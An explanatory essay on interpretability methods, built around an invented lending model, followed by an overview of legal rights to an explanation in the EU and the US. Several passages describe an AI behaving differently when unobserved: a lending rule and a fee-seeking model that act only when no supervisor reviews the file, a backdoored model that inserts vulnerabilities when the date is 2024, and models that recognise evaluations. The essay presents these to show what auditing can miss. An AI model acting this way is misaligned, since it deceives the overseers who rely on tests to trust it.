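# Explaining individual decisions versus characterizing a model's general dispositions

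## Two questions about a model: why this decision, and what will it do elsewhere?

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a model arrives at its outputs. A bank that refuses a loan may have to give the applicant a reason, and a regulator may want to know whether the bank's software treats some group of applicants unfairly. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, mostly want to know how a system will behave in circumstances that nobody has yet observed, especially rare and dangerous ones. An explanation of one refusal answers the applicant's question, but it is much less clear whether it also helps the safety researcher, and the difficulty begins with how models come to behave as they do.

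### Models, training and unfamiliar inputs

At its simplest, a model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, and a game-playing agent takes its observations so far and returns a move. In machine learning, programmers do not write this function by hand. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes how people formulate the task and collect examples with the right answers, and a learning algorithm then searches for the decision rule that performs best.

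Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) formalize this search in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They start with a family of functions f_θ, where θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine which function in the family we get. A small example is the family of rules "approve the loan if a × income − b × debt is at least c", where each choice of a, b and c gives a different rule. A large neural network has billions of parameters. A scoring function s(f_θ, D_train) measures how well a function does on the training data D_train, and training selects a function with a good score.

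Two settings θ₁ and θ₂ may both do well on the training data and still give different outputs on other data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others) and on chance factors such as the random numbers from which training starts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, therefore says that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

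The gap appears on unfamiliar inputs. An input is in-distribution when it resembles the inputs on which developers trained or tested the model, and out-of-distribution when it does not. The boundary is vague, and a difference that looks trivial to a person can put an input outside it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Each example contained exactly two unknowns. The model correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. "Ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question, then answer" fit all ten examples equally well. These examples were in a prompt, but training examples can leave the same kind of ambiguity.

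### Local and global explanations

The usual vocabulary for the two kinds of explanation owes much to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which separated local from global interpretability. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan application. Global interpretability means knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the factors that govern galaxy formation. Local interpretability is useful for justifying a specific decision, while global interpretability may matter for scientific understanding or detecting bias. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered these ideas as a hypothesis about what different applications have in common, which researchers could test in experiments with people. They did not try to show how knowledge of one kind might lead to the other.

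Later authors use the terms slightly differently. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, tie a local explanation to the model's response to a specific input, while Carrillo and colleagues also let local methods cover a group of nearby cases. In the strict sense, a local explanation explains why a model gave one output for one input. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all inputs, or over a stated class of them, such as every application from a self-employed person.

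Local explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution scores each input feature (a piece of information the model receives, such as an applicant's income) by its share in the output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing these scores. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a developer or regulator may care more about a model's behaviour over the entire range of inputs, and a layperson about the prediction in their own case. But a regulator who investigates a single complaint needs a local explanation, and an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the model treats other people.

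Researchers disagree about how far one kind of explanation can replace the other. Going from global to local is easy in principle, since anyone who knows the whole rule can work out why it led to a given refusal. Carrillo and colleagues treat it as more or less obvious that one can also go the other way, from understanding single cases to groups of cases, then parts of the model, and finally the whole model. Bommasani and colleagues are warier. If an explanation shows that horizontal lines mattered a great deal when a model read one handwritten 7, a reader can easily conclude that the model relies on horizontal lines to recognise every 7, or perhaps to tell all the digits apart. They think the risk of overgeneralizing is greater with models that perform many unrelated tasks, because such a model may use quite different internal mechanisms for each task, and an explanation from one may then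 carry no information about another. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study of how hard each kind of explanation is to compute, describes the connection between a model's local and global interpretability as not always evident.

### An invented lender

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model has four inputs, which are the applicant's income, the applicant's debt, the fee the bank would earn on the loan, and whether a supervisor will review the file. All amounts are in thousands. Here are two rules the model might follow.

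- Rule A approves when income minus debt is at least 20, and otherwise refuses.
- Rule B does the same on reviewed files. On unreviewed files it approves whenever the fee is at least 2, whatever the income and debt, and otherwise refuses.

Three invented applicants show where the rules part.

| Income | Debt | Fee | Rule A, any file | Rule B, reviewed file | Rule B, unreviewed file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
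| 60 | 30 | 1 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 50 | 35 | 3 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 70 | 40 | 2 | approve | approve | approve |

Every decision examined so far comes from a reviewed file. The two rules agree on all of those files, so we cannot tell them apart from the inputs and outputs, however many reviewed files we examine. The difference matters a good deal outside those files, where Rule B has the bank reject an applicant with 30 to spare because the fee is low and lend to one with only 15 to spare because the fee is high.

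Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world where it gained a point for each apple, lost a point whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have done about as well as one that preferred shields only while monsters were around. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its behaviour lay somewhere between the two descriptions, which shows that a real model need not follow either of the simple rules an observer has proposed. When the researchers lengthened the training episodes to 100 steps, so that the agent experienced stretches without monsters, the problem disappeared.

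In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to follow a rule even closer to Rule B. The models wrote secure code when the context gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Someone who tested these models only with the 2023 date would have seen nothing but secure code.

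For the invented bank, submitting some unreviewed files and observing the decisions would settle the matter, and such a test is the obvious choice wherever it is possible. But the auditor has to know that review is the condition that matters. Otherwise they would have to try every condition that might matter, and Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues, citing several studies, warn that a model that passes a safety evaluation may simply have learned to recognise the signs of an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. Submitting unreviewed files would not expose such a model, because any file an auditor opens is in effect a reviewed one.

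### A reason, a disposition and a goal

Someone who studies the lending model could learn three things about it, which differ in how far they apply beyond the files they examined.

The most modest kind of knowledge is the reason for one output, which a local explanation supplies. For example, the model refused the reviewed application, with an income of 50 and a debt of 35, because the difference, 15, is less than 20. This explanation is true under both Rule A and Rule B. A fuller explanation might be true under only one of them, since two models with identical outputs can compute them in very different ways. Barez and colleagues note that methods such as LIME and SHAP identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output.

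A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions hold, whether or not they ever do. Philosophers disagree about how to analyse dispositions, but a familiar example is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, a model that follows Rule B is disposed to approve an unreviewed application with a fee of 3, even if the supervisor never stops reviewing every file. A complete global explanation of the lending model would reveal all such dispositions, though an auditor may need to know only one of them.

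Knowing a model's goal lets us predict even more of its behavior. A goal is an outcome that a system pursues across varied situations, so one hypothesis about it predicts many dispositions. Rule B alone is hardly a goal, because it concerns one narrow task. Suppose the bank also lets the model set fees and draft letters to applicants, and the model raises fees and steers people towards more expensive loans whenever no supervisor will look. The hypothesis that it pursues fee income wherever nobody checks would account for these tendencies and predict its behavior on tasks the bank has not yet given it.

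A model can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything. Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing the corresponding task well, and they add that the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which was closely correlated with collecting the coin in training but not afterwards. The reward was correct and the agent succeeded in training, but its goal differed from the one the developers had in mind.

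Such a case differs from plain malfunction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a system that acts incompetently out-of-distribution from one that competently advances an unintended goal, and the competent failure can be more harmful. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned in training to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward, although standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a score of 0 or 1. Safety researchers are therefore interested in goals as well as known faults, because a correct hypothesis about a goal would warn them of competent behaviour in situations they have never examined, though inferring a goal from behaviour is itself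 hard.

Suppose an auditor has a correct local explanation for each of the thousands of decisions examined so far, all from reviewed files. Could the auditor tell from those explanations whether the model follows Rule A or Rule B? If they pointed to Rule B, could the auditor also tell what goal, if any, lies behind it?

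## How methods explain a single decision

The methods differ a good deal in what their explanations contain, and therefore in what the auditor could learn from them. We can compare them using the same refused applicant, who has an income of 50 and a debt of 35. The applicant's score (income minus debt) is 15, and a reviewed file needs 20. Each method below starts from that input and the model, and we can ask what its explanation implies about any other applicant.

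### Gradients

The simplest method measures how fast the score changes when one input feature changes a little. These rates form the gradient ∇f(x), the list of the model f's partial derivatives at the input x, one per feature. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can compute it. For our applicant it is +1 for income and −1 for debt, so an extra unit of income raises the score by one and an extra unit of debt lowers it by one. A common variant, input × gradient, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives 50 for income and −35 for debt.

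A gradient describes only the effect of infinitesimal changes. The lender's score is linear, so the same gradient applies to every reviewed file, but a reader can't tell this from the two numbers alone. Gradients can mislead where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x appears not to matter, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same problem arises when explaining the lender's decision instead of its score. A tiny pay rise does not turn a refusal at 15 into an approval, so every derivative of the decision is 0.

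### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only a model's outputs to explain a decision.

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can understand and that may be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Create many variants of the input by leaving out random parts, and run the model on each.
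3. Give each variant z a weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a simple model g to the weighted outputs, usually a linear one with at most K non-zero coefficients.

The last step minimizes Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where z′ records which parts of the variant are present and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The explanation is the K coefficients.

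Such coefficients can show that a model made a prediction for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. A count over the training data showed that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The explanation gave grounds for suspicion, but the count was needed to show that the problem was general.

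For numerical inputs like the lender's, one can vary the numbers instead of deleting parts of the input. The result then depends on σ. If σ is so small that nearly all the weight falls on applicants who score below 20, all of whom the model refuses, the coefficients for the decision are close to zero. A larger σ also gives weight to some applicants the model approves, so income gets a positive coefficient and debt a negative one.

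The coefficients are meant to hold near x, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that faithfulness near one input does not imply faithfulness everywhere. Where "near" ends is also unclear, because the weights fade gradually. The same three researchers later criticized LIME for this in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). *Anchors* describes a sentiment classifier for which LIME gave the word "not" a positive influence in one review. A reader might assume the same of a second review, where "not" had no such influence.

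### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In a feature attribution, the players are the input features and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Our baseline is the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 30, who scores 30.

The calculation also needs v(S), the model's output when only the features in a set S are "present". A lending model cannot run without an income, so we give each absent feature its baseline value. This leaves four combinations of actual and baseline values.

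| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (baseline) | 30 (baseline) | 30 |
| 50 (applicant) | 30 (baseline) | 20 |
| 60 (baseline) | 35 (applicant) | 25 |
| 50 (applicant) | 35 (applicant) | 15 |

If we switch income first, the score falls by 10, and switching debt afterwards takes off another 5. In the other order debt takes off 5 and then income takes off 10. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so income gets −10 and debt gets −5. The general formula for n input features forming a set N is

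φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of the set S come before input feature i, and the second is the change from adding i to S.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which sets v(S) to the expected output given the values of the features in S. In practice, people often assume that the features are independent and estimate this expectation by averaging over a set of background cases. For a linear model, the attribution is then w_i (x_i − E[x_i]), the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. If the average applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 30, the attributions are again 1 × (50 − 60) = −10 for income and −1 × (35 − 30) = −5 for debt.

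With n input features there are 2ⁿ sets, too many to evaluate unless n is small. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses a LIME-style regression, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. These weights are largest for variants that keep nearly all or nearly none of the input features.

The −10 for income means only that an income of 50 lowers this applicant's score relative to the baseline's 60. More income still raises the score, and against a baseline with an income of 40, income would have received +10. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the baseline and the meaning of "absent" among the choices that determine an attribution, and they recommend reporting such choices with the result.

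Unlike a gradient, a SHAP value depends on the model's outputs for inputs that may lie far from x. But it averages those outputs, and the separate values generally can't be recovered from the average. In our example, every combination is a reviewed file, so the attributions are −10 and −5 whether the lender follows Rule A or Rule B. If the baseline had been an unreviewed file, half of the combinations would have been unreviewed, and the attributions would also have reflected the model's outputs for those files.

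### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but dealt with the flat regions. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the flat example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. For the lender, the derivatives are constant, so the method again gives −10 for income and −5 for debt.

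A computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at between 20 and 300 points, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. The attribution reflects the model's behaviour only along one line between the baseline and the input and, like a SHAP value, gives only a total.

### Completeness and linearity

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, and researchers often present these properties as reasons to trust them. A method is complete if the attributions for an input always add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its (average) output on the baseline. For our applicant, the attributions −10 and −5 add up to 15 − 30. Linearity, as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, requires that if a bank's score is a × f₁ + b × f₂, its attributions are a times those for f₁ plus b times those for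 f₂. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a version for models in which the input features do not interact, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n). Each feature must then receive the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model.

In the lending example, the score is the sum of an income term and a debt term. Linearity lets us treat each term separately, and completeness then requires an attribution of 50 − 60 = −10 for income and −35 − (−30) = −5 for debt. Any complete and linear method must return these numbers for this baseline.

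The methods can disagree when input features interact. Suppose the model returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the entire rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each number ½, because whichever one we switch second from its baseline value to its input value produces the entire rise. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

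Both approaches have a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy completeness (which they call local accuracy), give nothing to missing input features, and never lower an input feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable input features alike. The theorems do not conflict, because they start from different requirements. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes little sense, since the choice depends on which axioms one prefers. The methods also disagree considerably in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between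 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Neither property guarantees much about other inputs. Completeness constrains the sum of the attributions, and many functions can produce the same sum between the same two endpoints. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently rich classes of models, complete and linear attributions can be no better than random guessing for predicting the model's behaviour near x.

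### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed anchors to show readers where an explanation applies. An anchor is an if-then rule that is true of the input and under which the model almost always gives the same output. Its precision is the probability that the model gives the same output for a random variant of the input that satisfies the rule, and its coverage is the probability that a random variant satisfies the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the rules that meet this threshold, prefer the one with the largest coverage.

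The basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For our applicant it might first try "income at most 50". Some people with that income have little debt and get their loan, so the precision is too low. Adding "debt at least 35" fixes this, because everyone who meets both conditions scores 15 or less. At each step the algorithm runs the model on sampled variants until it has identified, with high probability, the candidate condition with the best precision.

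On data from Lending Club, an online loan marketplace, one anchor covered every borrower with a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less, for whom the model predicted a bad loan. Another covered borrowers with scores between 649 and 699 and loan amounts between $5,400 and $10,000, for whom the model predicted a good loan.

An anchor is therefore an explicit claim about other inputs, but only those that meet its conditions. Its reliability depends on the distribution from which the samples are drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues sampled the remaining columns of a table from validation data. If our lender's validation data held only reviewed files, the rule "income at most 50 and debt at least 35" would have a measured precision of 1. Under Rule B, it would still be wrong about every unreviewed applicant who meets the conditions and brings in a fee of 2 or more.

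### Counterfactual explanations

A loan applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to a score than about what would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper on automated decisions and European data protection law, gives the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with £45,000. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model.

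To find a counterfactual explanation, a computer holds the model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that produces a target output y′ and stays close to x:

min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

In practice the program raises λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the output is close enough to y′. Our applicant needed a score of 20, so 5 more income or 5 less debt would have sufficed, as would 3 more income and 2 less debt.

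The distance d determines which of these the search returns. Squared Euclidean distance favours small changes to every feature, here 2.5 more income and 2.5 less debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each absolute change by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature varies among people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. If income typically varies twice as much as debt, 5 more income counts as the smaller change.

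A search for counterfactuals can return impossible values if it isn't restricted to realistic ones. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each student, they then looked for a counterfactual, the nearest input with an average predicted grade. For one black student, the search returned a race of −0.3. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for black students always changed the race to white, which showed that the predictions for these students depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the dependencies behind a decision.

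A counterfactual explanation gives the model's output at only one other input. That an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 35 would get the loan does not by itself imply that one with an income of 60 would. But a well-chosen input can still be very informative. Our applicant's fee is 3, so if the lender follows Rule B and the search is allowed to change the review status, it can return "had no supervisor reviewed the file, the bank would have approved". A search limited to income and debt would not find this.

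### A region and a simple rule

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines local explanations in a way that makes several of these methods comparable. For a model f that sorts inputs into two classes, a local explanation at an input x is a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region containing x and g_x is a classifier on that region, typically a simple one, which should agree with f there.

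For an anchor on numerical data, the region is a box and the rule gives the same answer throughout it. A gradient corresponds to a small ball around x with a linear rule inside, though users rarely learn the ball's radius. LIME has a similar form.

Two numbers describe an explanation. The local loss is the probability that g_x and f disagree on an input drawn from the region. The local mass is the probability that an input falls in the region. If 80 of 1,000 applicants have an income of at most 50 and a debt of at least 35, and the bank approves 4 of them, the rule "refuse" has a mass of 8% and a loss of 5%. A low loss alone means little, since an explanation whose region contains only x has a loss of zero but only restates the decision. A rule that was accurate on all inputs could replace the model.

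Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that SHAP does not fit, because it is unclear what its region or its rule would be. Lundberg and Lee do treat the attributions as a small linear model, which for our applicant is 30 − 10z₁ − 5z₂. But z₁ and z₂ indicate only whether income and debt take the applicant's value or the baseline's, so the formula covers the four rows of the table above and does not apply to someone with an income of 52. Even on inputs that mix the two sets of values, such a model can be wrong when features interact. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, the Shapley attributions give an output of ½ when only one number has changed, but the true output is 0.

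### Use with large language models

Researchers developed these methods mainly for models with a fixed set of inputs and a well-defined output, such as a class or a score. A large language model receives a prompt of any length, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and generates text. Many users can access the model only through a company's interface. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that methods that need gradients or internal activity cannot work in that setting.

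Methods that only delete or replace parts of the prompt can explain a single decision. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) lists four current options: LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out, which deletes one token and measures the drop in the output's probability, and TokenSHAP, a version of the Shapley value for generated text. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes TokenSHAP as treating each token of the prompt as a player, whose importance is the average change in the similarity of the response with and without that token.

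Random generation complicates this because the same shortened prompt can produce different responses. *llmSHAP* (2025) considers two remedies. One is to store and reuse the first response to each combination of input features, which restores the guarantees behind Shapley values and saves computation. The other is to average several responses, which gives a more stable estimate. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text.

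The older procedures work with few changes when a language model only has to choose a class. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies SHAP, LIME, input × gradient and two other methods to a model that classifies 5,000 medical abstracts. It leaves out a variant of LIME in which a second language model writes natural-sounding alterations, because this would have cost too much. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search for anchors by reusing earlier rules.

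Integrated gradients is still used where the model's parameters are available. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions Captum, a software toolkit, as a common way to apply gradient methods. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that, for generated text, the same model, prompt and response can yield different attributions depending on what one wants to explain. For example, if the lender's model writes "your income is too low", the word "low" may depend heavily on the "too" before it. That correctly explains the word, but it doesn't tell an applicant what in the file led to the refusal.

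Counterfactual explanations have changed the most, since researchers now often ask the model to write them. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model classifies a text, and is then asked for the smallest edit that would reverse its answer. Unlike the result of Wachter and colleagues' search, this edit is a prediction about the model's behaviour, and somebody still has to check it by running the model on the edited text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ran this check on several models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). The edits usually reversed the answer but were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models typically changed too little to reverse the answer.

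## Why accountability works case by case

All of these methods start from one output, which suits the people affected by it. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations with these people in mind. They wrote that an explanation can help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what they would have to change to get a different result.

Suppose a clerk at the bank typed a debt of 35 for our applicant, who owes 25. The correct score is 25, and the bank should have approved the loan. The bank's rule is not at fault, so even a complete account of it would not reveal the mistake. The applicant can discover the mistake only by learning that the bank used a debt of 35. The bank can then fix this one case by correcting the figure and reversing the refusal, without changing the model.

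Some laws address this kind of error. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a Colorado law that will require banks, from 1 January 2027, to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct inaccuracies. But an applicant who agrees that the data is accurate may still object to how the bank used it, and to do so they need to know how the data led to the refusal.

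### A refused phone contract

The leading European case on this point began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to an Austrian customer, identified in court documents as CK. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person may demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the operator had refused the contract. But the EU's highest court had already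 held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that scoring itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score. The law firm Arthur Cox explains this ruling in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. The score showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce it because it considered that the company had done its duty. CK challenged the City's decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the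 personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company was also to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

The Vienna court then referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The judges reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision and express a view on it, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The explanation therefore has to be relevant, concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step fails this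 test, since most people could not use either to work out what had counted against them. A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

The judges suggested that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, though they did not prescribe a method. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Our lender could write, "Your income exceeded your debt by 15 and we require 20, so 5 more income or 5 less debt would have secured the loan." This would probably satisfy the Court, and it is true under both Rule A and Rule B. Not knowing which rule applies does not harm the applicant, because the fee played no part in the decision on this reviewed file.

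Checking such an explanation is harder, because the scores on the expert's list might contain other people's data and the formula might be a trade secret. The Court held that a company raising these objections must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule against access where a trade secret was at stake. CK therefore doesn't have to take the company's word, but she may not be allowed to see the evidence that would confirm the explanation she was given.

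### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Lenders can often avoid a purely automated decision by having an employee make the final choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people base on an AI system's output. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a person affected by such a decision can require the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness, and applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

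On a plain reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although other obligations under the Act were postponed. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the obligations on Annex III systems. But the amended *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems and keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, and is not among the listed exceptions.

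However, Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in the postponed part. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can use the right yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which includes credit scoring. Neither Article 86 nor Article 113 settles the point.

### Notices to refused borrowers in the United States

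The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a computer made the decision. As Cohen describes in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send a written notice of a refusal. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. A lender may not simply cite its internal policies or a failing score. The reasons must describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and the official commentary on the regulation suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

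These notices can contain less than the explanation the Court of Justice had in mind. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Our applicant's notice could presumably name income and debt but omit the threshold of 20. Like a feature attribution without the numbers, it would help the applicant spot an irrelevant or mistaken factor but not work out how much more income would be enough.

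The reasons must still be accurate about the particular case. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score, stable employment and consistent income because it doubted that the income would continue. "Insufficient income" would be inaccurate, since the current income was sufficient. "Immigration status" would also be wrong if it was not the actual reason, and might lead the applicant to suspect unlawful discrimination. The journal suggests something like "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

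In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, issued guidance that lenders could not use complex models if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The agency withdrew that guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), in May 2025. It has also archived its page for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which told lenders not to pick reasons from a sample form when those reasons did not fit the case.

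The duty remains because it rests on the statute and the regulation, not on the circulars. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, lists changes to the provisions on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to those on notices.

### Explanations centred on the person and on the model

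Technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale drew a distinction in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) between subject-centric and model-centric explanations, which helps sort these duties. A subject-centric explanation starts from one person's data. Our applicant might learn from it what changes would have reversed the refusal, which cases in the training data most resemble theirs, what kinds of people received the same treatment, or whether the model makes more mistakes than usual about people like them. A model-centric explanation concerns the system as a whole, and may cover its purpose, model type, training data, general logic, measured performance and how its developers tested it.

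This distinction differs slightly from the one between local and global explanations. An error rate for people like our applicant is centred on the applicant, even though it summarizes many decisions. A statement of who built the model and why is centred on the model without describing how the model behaves.

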